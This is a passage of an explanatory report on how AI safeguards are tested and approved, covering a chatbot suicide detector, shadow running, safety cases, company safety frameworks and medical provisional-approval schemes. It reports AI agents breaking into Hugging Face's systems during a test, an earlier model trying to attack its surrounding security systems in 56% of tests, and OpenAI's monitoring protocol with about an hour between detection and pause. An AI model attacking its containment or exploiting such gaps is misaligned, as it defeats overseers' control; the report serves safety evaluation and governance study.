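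Replays are evidence that the detector would have noticed these particular cases, but there are usually few of them. If the detector flags all of 20 past incidents, it could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The operator also knows only about incidents that came to light, perhaps through a lawsuit or a grieving family. If engineers used the same cases to improve the detector, a perfect score means very little. Because a detector that flagged every conversation would also pass this test, harmless conversations need a separate one.

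A replay also becomes unrealistic after the first alert. The user wrote the rest of the transcript without seeing a banner, so it can't show what a banner would have changed.

### Shadow running

*Shadow running* means running the detector on live conversations and recording when it would show a banner, without showing one. Hospitals use the same method for medical AI and often call it a silent trial. It supports a stronger claim than a test set does, namely that the detector works on this service's actual users, with their slang, long conversations and true rate of suicidal thoughts.

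A silent trial can expose failures that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting a kidney obstruction in infants. In development it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen patient with the obstruction above one without it 90% of the time. When the model was tested on new patients, without doctors seeing its predictions, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, how often each kidney was obstructed, and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

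Shadow running is just as useful for catching false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a monitor for an AI agent that was already in use. On the monitor's first day in shadow mode, a rule against repetitive text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. If the monitor had been active, the false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. Those 26 days suggest that false alarms are now rare, but they give no evidence that the monitor would catch a real problem.

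For the companion chatbot, the operator would have clinicians check a random sample of the alerts. Checking 400 is enough to estimate the share that are right to within about three percentage points. Finding the users whom the detector missed is harder because they are among nearly a million others. A second AI model could help by choosing which conversations to read. In the Ash audit, clinicians using this method found 80 missed cases in about 340 conversations, whereas the random sample of 600 contained only six cases of any kind. This method can't find people whom both models overlook, so the operator should also read some conversations chosen at random.

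*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials that measure an outcome closely related to the one that matters. Hospitals can do this more easily because doctors can often wait to see whether the patient gets worse. The chatbot's operator usually never learns what happened to a user, so it has to compare one reading of the conversation with another. Even in health care, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running these trials.

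Testing a suicide detector silently also raises an ethical problem that is less acute in a hospital. During a silent trial of software for reading chest X-rays, radiologists still examine every patient. If the chatbot's detector runs in shadow mode for a week, it will correctly flag 1,350 people and nobody will help them. They will be no worse off than before, but the operator will have a record that they may be in danger, and ignoring it would be hard to defend. The operator could limit the shadow period to a week or two, or agree beforehand to switch on the banner for a user if a clinician reads their conversation and sees immediate danger. The second option makes the trial slightly less silent, which seems a small drawback. Either way, the detector reads everyone's conversations, so users lose some privacy before they get any benefit.

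### What happens after the banner appears

All of this evidence comes from conversations in which nobody has seen the banner, so it can't show whether people will call the number. A simulated user's claim to have called is only a language model's prediction of what a person would do, and people who say in an interview that they would call may not do so when they see the banner at two in the morning.

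Testing a suicide-risk detector without releasing it can't show whether users will stop confiding in the chatbot, or switch to another, once they know it checks for signs of suicide. Suppose one in ten of the 1,500 users at risk left for a chatbot without a detector. The operator would see 150 fewer people in danger, so its figures would look better even though those users had only moved elsewhere. Stamatis and colleagues studied 20,000 real conversations and still list the effect of safety measures on engagement and help-seeking as a question for future research.

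## Writing and judging the case for a safeguard

By the end of testing, an operator may have clinicians' labels, simulated conversations, two weeks of shadow running and an argument about how the banner could save lives. Someone must still combine these into a reason for switching the detector on. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

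### What goes into a safety case

A safety case begins with a *claim*. For the detector, it might be:

> Switching on the banner for adult users of this chatbot for the next six months will probably help more people than it harms.

That would be enough to permit adding a banner to a chatbot already on the market. But to release a dangerous chatbot on the grounds that it has a detector, a company would have to claim that the remaining harm stays below a stated level.

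The operator can't test such a broad claim directly, so it splits the claim into smaller ones and gives *evidence* for each. It also needs an *argument* explaining why the evidence supports the claim, a step that people often skip because it seems obvious. "The detector caught 90% of at-risk users in our test set" is evidence. It supports "the detector will catch most at-risk users after release" only if the test conversations resemble real ones, which is an *assumption* that the operator should write down. Finally, the operator lists *defeaters*, findings that would make the argument fail. A short case might look like this:

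| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags at least 80% of at-risk users | Clinicians' labels on a test set and on a sample from shadow running | Clinicians can recognise risk from text alone | A second clinical team finds many cases that the first one missed |
| Some people who see the banner will get help | Research on crisis services, and test calls to the helpline | A banner works at least a little like a referral from a person | Most users close the banner without reading it |
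| The banner does little harm to people who don't need it | The false alarm rate in shadow running, and interviews with volunteers who saw the banner | Volunteers react like ordinary users | Users in distress stop confiding in the chatbot or leave for another one |
| The operator can notice a failure and switch off the banner within a day | A rehearsal | Someone with the authority to act is always on duty | Nobody responds during an unannounced rehearsal |

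The claim that some people will get help has the weakest support, because nobody has yet seen a user respond to this banner. Better writing can't make up for that, so the main claim can only be that the banner will probably do more good than harm, not that it will prevent a particular number of deaths.

Splitting up a claim can also make a case look stronger than it is. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four smaller claims, and the main claim needs all of them. If the four are independent, the reviewer should be only about 66% (0.9⁴) confident that all are true. If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

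Some risk will remain however good the case is. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers usually remove a hazard if they can, reduce it if they can't, and then record the remaining risk. A named *risk owner* decides whether to accept that risk. In Britain, that person has to show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In the earlier example, raising the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% would spare about 9,000 people in a million an unnecessary banner each week. If an engineer could do that in a few days, the operator could hardly call the existing false alarms acceptable.

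### How regulators approve aircraft and reactors

Statistics can't prove in advance that software will almost never fail, and older industries have found different ways to approve it anyway.

Civil aviation judges software by how it was developed. The software standard DO-178C sets objectives that depend on how bad a failure could be, and software that could bring down an aircraft has to meet 71 of them. Its developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For many objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

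This method depends on knowing what each part of the program is for. A neural network has no line of code for recognising a veiled remark about death. The operator can still record where the network's training conversations came from, who labelled them and who reviewed each change. Those records could expose careless work, but a carefully built detector may still perform poorly.

Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two independent lines of argument when a computer system protects a reactor. The first covers how well the developers built the system. The second rests on examination and testing of the finished product by people independent of the supplier. Under this model, the operator would document how it built the detector, and then outside clinicians and engineers would test it on conversations its developers had never seen.

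Two lines of argument help most when they can't fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 10% chance of making an unacceptable detector look acceptable. If they are independent, the chance that both do so is 1%. But if half of each 10% comes from one shared assumption, the chance is slightly over 5%. Both lines of argument for the detector could easily depend on the assumption that clinicians can recognise suicidal thinking from text. To avoid relying on this assumption, the outside team could ask consenting users directly how they were feeling and compare their answers with the detector's results.

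American nuclear rules deal more directly with technology that has no record. Under 10 CFR 50.43(e), a company that proposes a reactor with innovative safety features must use analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these to show that each feature works and that the features don't interfere with one another in unacceptable ways. It also needs enough data to check the analytical tools behind its predictions. Otherwise, the company can test a prototype plant, and the regulator may impose extra conditions on the plant's location, safety features or operation to protect staff and the public during the tests.

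The rule on combined effects matters for the detector because a good banner could appear beside a chatbot reply that tells the user to ignore it. Testing the two separately would miss this. The prototype option is probably the most useful idea for AI safeguards, because it lets people learn from real operation while acknowledging that the safety features are unproven. A detector's "prototype" could be a pilot limited to adults, with clinicians on call. The comparison is less reassuring for a frontier model because a stolen model can run anywhere, while regulators can put a prototype reactor far from a city.

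### A training run on hold

A safety case for a frontier AI model usually depends on one of three arguments, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These are inability (the model can't do the dangerous thing), control (it can, but safeguards would prevent the harm) and alignment (it is unlikely to try).

From the summer of 2026, OpenAI could no longer use the inability argument for its model Astra. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then found early signs that Astra, which was not involved in that incident, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused some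 training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would first do smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says the company first put new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. In August, OpenAI had said it was also waiting for more evidence of alignment. The September post reports encouraging alignment results, but they are for Astra itself, while the run was for future versions. The post doesn't explain what the smaller runs found or how much evidence would have been enough.

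The best of these results comes from simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though by the rule of three, 100 tests without an attempt would rule out only rates above about 3%. The improvement also depends on Astra behaving the same way outside tests.

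Another assumption, that good results for one version apply to the next, is doubtful. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI later scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. An OpenAI vice-president told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment.

Later in September, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before large training runs of this kind. The case would have to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would rely heavily on control. OpenAI describes a monitoring system that uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims for the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false,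 and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. Even if everything went to plan, the activity could therefore continue for about an hour after it was detected. The safety case would need an argument that the model couldn't do severe damage in that hour, perhaps because the training environment has no route to the internet. A reviewer could then look for such a route, since finding one would be a clear defeater.

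### What companies have promised to prove

OpenAI's decisions at least left a public record. Most companies describe how they would make such decisions in *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

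The review found that no company had proved its safeguards sufficient to meet its own thresholds. No company scored above 25% on this criterion for its safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored 50% for its security measures because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of them. Measures against losing control of an AI system scored lower still, with a median of 6%.

The companies rarely specified what would make a safeguard "sufficient". None had set a measurable requirement for its safeguards against misuse, such as a 1% limit on the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards) that succeed. Without such a requirement, testers can't show that a safeguard falls short of it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also contained clauses that let the companies consider how much risk they would add to what competitors were already causing. Under such a clause,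 a safeguard could become "sufficient" because a competitor had released something riskier.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company that tests its safeguards well but promises little would do badly. The scoring involves judgement, and the criteria come from an ideal framework that one of the reviewers had helped to propose. Companies have also changed their practices since the review. But readers can check whether a framework contains a measurable limit without relying on the percentages. The review found that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so competitors' own documents show that firmer commitments are possible.

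### What the law asks for

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a statement that a developer "may consider" further safeguards is much harder to violate than a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1%.

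The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks." Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a safety case. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must write a report justifying why its risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are defeaters, though the code doesn't use that term.

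Neither law requires a developer to get an official's approval of its argument before release. The laws may also do little to regulate training. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework applies the company's risk assessment to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. That seems to exclude a model still in training that nobody is using yet.

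Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including a lack of safety evidence before release and a lack of independent checks on companies' claims. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

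According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants mandatory safety assessments with independent scrutiny before anyone deploys a high-risk system. Developers would have to substantiate their safety claims and give outside evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could demand independent verification, pause risky training and delay or ban a release. Companies would then have to defend the safety cases they publish. These are recommendations to the government, and Parliament would still have to pass a bill.

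All these rules mainly cover the most capable or dangerous systems. They probably wouldn't apply to a companion chatbot's suicide detector, even though a safety case for it would be much easier to write.

### Whether AI safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing the finished engine is only one step. AI developers tend to start the safety case when the model is ready for release, and to argue that the model is safe because testers didn't find it doing anything dangerous.

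A late start also leaves a company with fewer options. Before training, it could remove information about biological weapons from the data. Once the model has learned that information, the company has to rely on refusals and filters to keep users from getting it. By then the company has also spent a lot of money and announced a release date, so the safety case may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, similarly complains that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

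Their more detailed objections are also useful. One published template supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with test results alone, without explaining why passing those tests rules out such an attack. Another influential paper, by Clymer and colleagues, considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under that definition, a chatbot that worsened individual users' suicidal thoughts might never count as a hazard.

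Some of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues goes too far. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers they criticise, already says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and adding safeguards as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it discusses earlier stages briefly, so their dispute with this paper is mostly about how much detail it should have included. They also go too far in arguing that there is no reason to use safety cases if AI developers borrow no relevant techniques from older industries, because writing down claims and assumptions would still help a reviewer find mistakes.

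They are less convincing on the worst risks. They note that if a release had any chance of causing human extinction, multiplying probability by severity would seem to give an infinite risk, and they suggest that the "reasonably practicable" test eases this problem. It is hard to see how, because no cost would be grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Someone would still have to decide what probability of extinction is low enough to accept.

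The strongest counterargument comes from Lee and colleagues, who point out that developers can't infer a large model's behaviour from its design. Tests on the finished model therefore matter more than they would for an engine. This is a good reason to test late, but it doesn't justify waiting until then to begin the safety argument. A safety case before training, as OpenAI proposed, would meet part of the criticism if the company kept revising it as results came in.

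### Who should judge the case

The people who built a safeguard should write its safety case, because they know most about how it works. But they shouldn't be its only judges, because they choose which tests to run and which results to emphasise, and they usually want to release the product. Even without that incentive, if they never thought of a way the safeguard could fail, neither the safeguard nor the safety case will address it.

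Companies sometimes rule against themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. These decisions were probably expensive, and they are evidence that self-assessment is not always a formality. But outsiders can't tell from them how many doubtful models the same people approved. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI, which built the model's safeguards and set the standard for judging them, says it believes they sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm under its own framework.

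Lee and colleagues propose that developers build the safety case, a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep approved versions so that others can compare systems and trace changes. The Commons committee would separate the roles further. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary of its proposals, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the requirements. This separation seems right, because being able to estimate how likely an epidemic is gives engineers no special authority to decide what chance of one the public should accept.

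IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the British prime minister wants independent experts to assess how well companies manage risks, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has included independent evaluators in his principles for AI legislation. Such reviewers add little if they see only the results that the developer selects, or if they need the developer's permission to publish. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies promised in its framework not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, and that seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

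Reviewers should also try to defeat the safety case, for example by writing the best case that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers recommend reviewing such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, but these are weak reasons not to use both. For the detector, the exercise might take an outside clinician and an engineer a week. They could choose their own test conversations and search the shadow-running records for cases the detector missed, subject to the operator's privacy promises to users.

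Outside reviewers will usually know less about the system than its developers, and they can share the developers' assumptions, especially if they trained in the same field. The operator should therefore have to answer their objections in writing and say which ones it can't answer. For a banner, a senior manager could reasonably accept the remaining risk after reading that exchange. If the detector were the only reason for letting a dangerous chatbot onto the market, someone outside the company with the power to refuse should make the decision.

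## Granting provisional approval: the record in medicine

Even a good safety case for the detector leaves open whether people who see the banner will call the number. Whoever judges the case can refuse the detector, approve it permanently, or grant a *provisional approval*, which allows use for a limited time or in a limited amount on condition that the operator produces further evidence. Medical regulators have granted such approvals for more than thirty years, first for drugs and more recently for apps, so there is a record of how often the evidence arrived and what happened when it didn't.

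### The terms of the exchange

A provisional approval lets a company release a product before it has the evidence normally required, on the promise of better evidence by a deadline. Users bear the risk of an unproven product in the meantime. If the evidence never comes, they have taken that risk for nothing, and the regulator has in effect lowered its standard without saying so.

To prevent that, the approval has to settle several questions before the first user arrives:

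- Who may use the product, how many of them, and for what purpose?
- Which study will the company run, with what comparison, and what result would count as success?
- When are the results due?
- Who pays for the product and the study while the answer is unknown?
- What happens if the study is late, negative or unclear?

People tend to be vague about how a provisionally approved product would be withdrawn. At the start everyone hopes the product works, and planning its removal seems rude. By the deadline the company has customers, some of whom like the product, and to withdraw it the regulator would have to admit that it let them use something useless. The earlier case for a full release depended on withdrawal, which is more likely if the approval expires automatically.

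### Germany's prescription apps

Germany has a detailed scheme of this kind for software. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe health apps, and the statutory health insurers, which cover about 73 million people, have to pay for them. The apps are known as DiGA, short for the German for "digital health applications". Many provide cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, anxiety or insomnia, while others treat conditions such as back pain and obesity.

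Gensorowsky, Witte and colleagues (2022), in *Market access and value-based pricing of digital health applications in Germany*, describe how a health app is approved in Germany. It must be a low-risk medical device that meets requirements for safety, quality, data protection and data security. Its maker must also show a "positive healthcare effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as easier access to treatment. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides within three months and can't pause the review while it waits for answers.

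A maker that already has a suitable study can apply for a permanent listing. One that doesn't can apply for a provisional listing by submitting an evaluation of existing data on the app and a scientific plan for a study that could prove the benefit. It then has a year to run the study while insurers pay for the app. BfArM can extend this to two years at most.

The study must compare patients who use the app with patients who don't, and must reflect the care that people actually receive. The formal standard is low, since a retrospective study, which uses existing data, can be enough. The maker also chooses the comparison and the outcome, whereas a national committee sets both in advance when new drugs are assessed (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025, *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*).

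During the first year, the maker can largely set its own price. From the thirteenth month, the price is one negotiated with the insurers, or set by an arbitration board if they can't agree. If the negotiations or the study run late, the new price still applies from that month, and the company pays back the difference. The price of the insomnia app somnio, which had a permanent listing from the start, fell from €464 to about €225 for 90 days. The maker of a provisional app with the same two prices and 1,000 prescriptions a month would owe about €2.4 million after a ten-month extension, so it would gain little by stalling.

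The repayment doesn't cover the first year, however, so a company keeps what it charged then. One argument for this is that early income helps small firms pay for their studies. But Sippli and colleagues point out that the later price doesn't depend on how large a benefit the app has shown. Brönneke, Herr and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic HTA for digital health solutions*, add that price contracts must include components based on performance, which could be as simple as how often patients use the app. Use doesn't show that an app helps patients, so an insurer that paid for use would make the same mistake as a state that counted banners.

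### How many apps kept their place

Sippli and colleagues give the state of the directory on 16 June 2025:

| Status | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 44 |
| Provisional | 14 |
| Removed because the maker could not show a benefit | 6 |
| Removed because the maker could not complete its study | 1 |
| Removed at the maker's request | 4 |

Eleven of the 69 apps had therefore left, seven because the evidence was inadequate or never arrived. Brönneke and colleagues leave open whether such removals show that the system works or that insurers overspent on unproven apps. Both may be true, but a scheme that never removed anything would be more worrying, since some plausible products are bound to fail. By the end of 2024, insurers had spent €234 million on all DiGA, including those that had proved their benefit at the start.

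The studies often took longer than planned. Mäder, Timpel and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence requirements of permanently listed digital health applications (DiGA) and their implementation*, examined the 13 apps with permanent listings in November 2022. Only four had begun with a provisional listing, and all four had needed more time, from three months for the tinnitus app Kalmeda to ten months for the obesity app zanadio. The sample is small and excludes makers that gave up early. Still, a regulator that sets a one-year deadline should probably expect requests for more time.

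BfArM can keep an app for only some diagnoses or patients. The makers of Selfapy, a depression course, sought approval for nine diagnoses and proved a benefit for two. BfArM approved Vivira, an app for back pain, for 20 of the 45 diagnoses its makers had sought. Zanadio could be prescribed only to women, because too few men had taken part in its trial. Likewise, if a detector helped adults but its study included too few teenagers, the operator could keep it for adults only.

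### What the studies were worth

All 13 makers in the 2022 analysis had run randomised trials, although the rules would have accepted less, and Mäder and colleagues concluded that the apps exceeded the official standard. Sippli and colleagues were much more critical. They assessed all 23 approval studies they could find by March 2024, covering 21 apps. Every study reported a statistically significant benefit, usually a medium or large one, but also had a high risk of bias. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but bias can still arise afterwards.

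One problem was that more patients dropped out of the groups with the app (21.7% on average) than out of the control groups (11.8%), which can make a useless app appear to help. Suppose an app does nothing, and 40 of the 100 patients in each group get better anyway. If only patients who haven't improved leave, 22 from the app group and 12 from the control group, then 40 of the remaining 78 app users are better (51%), against 40 of the remaining 88 in the control group (45%). Researchers can limit this error by analysing everyone they assigned to a group and testing different assumptions about those who left, but Sippli and colleagues found that many of the studies didn't do enough to rule it out.

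Most outcomes also came from patients' own answers to questionnaires, and the patients knew whether they had the app. Someone who has spent three months on a course may want to believe that it worked. Sippli and colleagues rated 21 of the 23 studies at high risk of bias for reasons like this, though they question whether the rating method is always fair to patients' reports. The rating does seem harsh for depression, which nobody can measure without asking the patient, but the missing data are harder to excuse.

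The control group was usually made up of patients on a waiting list, who received their usual care and got the app some months later. This comparison shows whether adding the app is better than waiting, which is useful if patients would otherwise have to wait, but not whether the app is better than a self-help book. Patients who expect to get the app soon may also rate their condition more pessimistically or put off looking for other help, which makes the app look better than it is.

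*Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications published by the end of 2024 and found the same complaints throughout. In one set of 36 studies, 22 used waiting lists. In another of 39 trials, 29 were not blinded or didn't mention blinding, and only six gave the control group an active alternative. The publications discuss many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. A single reviewer also chose which publications to include.

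Zapp and colleagues put only part of the blame on the makers. A convincing fake app is hard to build, and a one-year provisional period discourages long follow-up. A deadline that is too long leaves an unproven product in use for years, but one that is too short leads the company to run whatever study fits. The German scheme fixes the period by law and lets companies adapt their studies to it. It would be better to work out how long an adequate study takes and set the deadline to match.

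Outsiders have little chance to learn from the failures. BfArM doesn't publish its assessments of the approval studies, and the studies of apps that failed to show a benefit stay private. The next company with a similar idea may have to rediscover the same problem with new patients.

### Drugs approved on a surrogate

The American equivalent for drugs is older. During the AIDS crisis, the FDA came under pressure to stop making dying patients wait for long trials, and in 1992 it introduced *accelerated approval*. A company with a drug for a serious condition can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. For HIV, the surrogates were blood measurements, which turned out to predict survival well. For cancer, a common surrogate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

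Tumour shrinkage has been a less reliable guide. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. In that time, confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases (43%). Some of the drugs in the other 26 cases may still help patients, because a trial can be too small or unfinished to show a benefit. The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, some on the basis of another surrogate.

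Many confirmatory trials are also late. In 2022, the inspector general of the American health department found that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Some delays are not the drugmaker's fault, because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might not get it.

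Withdrawing a provisional approval can take years, even after a clear result. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a large confirmatory trial found that it neither reduced premature births nor made babies healthier. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and a public hearing followed in 2022. The approval ended in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed.

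In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, when patients still have a reason to enrol. The FDA must specify conditions for the trial by the time of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies report on their progress about every six months, and the FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if its maker doesn't carry out the trial diligently or the drug's benefit isn't confirmed. These changes address the delays but do less to address poor surrogates, since the FDA still has to judge which ones are reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

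Britain's NICE introduced a lighter arrangement for medical technology, called early value assessment, in 2022. NICE can recommend that the health service use a promising product while its makers gather more evidence, or that hospitals use it only in research. It publishes a plan that lists the gaps in the evidence and how to fill them, and reviews the product again after a set period. In 2023 it assessed several digital therapies for depression and anxiety this way, which patients use with support from a therapist or other trained staff. Publishing the gaps makes it harder for a company to run an easier study instead. But a recommendation doesn't oblige the health service to buy the product, so a maker may not get enough patients to answer NICE's questions.

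### A therapy chatbot before the FDA

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). That month it asked a committee of outside advisers what evidence it should want for a mental health device that uses generative AI. The advice concerns medical devices, so it doesn't apply directly to companion chatbots, but therapy chatbots and companion chatbots would both have to recognise a user in danger.

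The FDA gave its advisory committee a hypothetical case in which an adult diagnosed with major depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. The product is a prescription chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members saw real benefits, especially for patients in rural areas and others with little access to care. They wanted a doctor to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse.

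According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members wanted trials before the chatbot goes on sale, with better comparisons than a waiting list and with patients like those who would use it. The trials should measure patients' daily functioning as well as their symptoms, and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. Testing should start under a clinician's supervision and move on in steps. After the chatbot goes on sale, members wanted its maker to watch for declining performance, excessive use, harm to patients, and gradual spread to unapproved uses.

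The supervised start affects how the results should be read. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his therapy chatbot, Therabot, had reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. During that trial, staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. The result is encouraging, but it is evidence for a chatbot supervised by staff, and a patient using it at home wouldn't have that supervision.

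The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, extending it to several conditions, and offering it to children. Committee members thought each of these riskier than the original and wanted correspondingly more evidence. For sale without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, for instance, they wanted proof that the product worked as well as it did under supervision. BfArM similarly limits an app to the diagnoses its maker has studied, but the committee was considering the limits beforehand.

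Speakers from outside the committee disagreed about how much could wait until after release. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen complained that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later, and said that before approving a model it should examine how the model's behaviour might drift. He also worried that companies would use an FDA authorisation to defend themselves when harmed patients sought redress. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, argued that existing rules already dealt with the risks of wellness products and that new ones shouldn't be too prescriptive. Abrams's proposal has a limit, because a company can't test before release how a model will behave after updates that it hasn't made yet. The FDA partly addresses this by letting companies submit plans for future changes.

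### TEMPO

The committee only gives advice. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes that the FDA kept collecting public comments until December. In January 2026 the FDA began taking expressions of interest in TEMPO, a pilot closer to a provisional approval, though it covers digital health in general.

According to Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins* (2026), the FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, which can include authorisation before sale and some rules on informed consent. In return, the manufacturer collects data while patients use the device, shares them with the FDA, and later applies for authorisation in the normal way. The FDA plans to admit about 40 manufacturers, up to ten of them in behavioural health, which includes depression and anxiety. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA selects 1st digital health device pilot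 participant* (2026) reports that in July the FDA chose the first, the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom, with a programme for people who have diabetes or are at risk of it.

TEMPO devices are for use within ACCESS, a payment model run by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people. Mondaq's *CMS And FDA Unveil A Digital Health Pilot For Chronic Conditions* explains that an organisation gets full payment only if enough of its patients reach health targets based on their condition at the start. TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* (2026) gives the payment as $180 to $360 for a patient's first year and lists Slingshot AI among the organisations accepted. Acceptance into ACCESS does not place an organisation in TEMPO, and acceptance into either is not evidence that a product works.

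Paying for results could reward a useless depression product, even though it sounds stricter than the German scheme. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many improve over the following months whatever they do. Measuring each patient against their own starting point counts all of that improvement as success. The FDA is settling detailed conditions with the participants, and TEMPO will produce much better evidence if those conditions include a comparison group and a date for the later application.

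### Terms that make failure less likely

Studies run late partly because the company can already sell the drug. The most useful remedy, which Congress adopted in 2022, is to have the study under way before access begins. Interim targets also help, because a regulator that learns in month four that a study has recruited a tenth of its patients can still intervene. Germany's retroactive price cut helps by making delay less profitable, although it would be stronger if it also applied to part of the first year.

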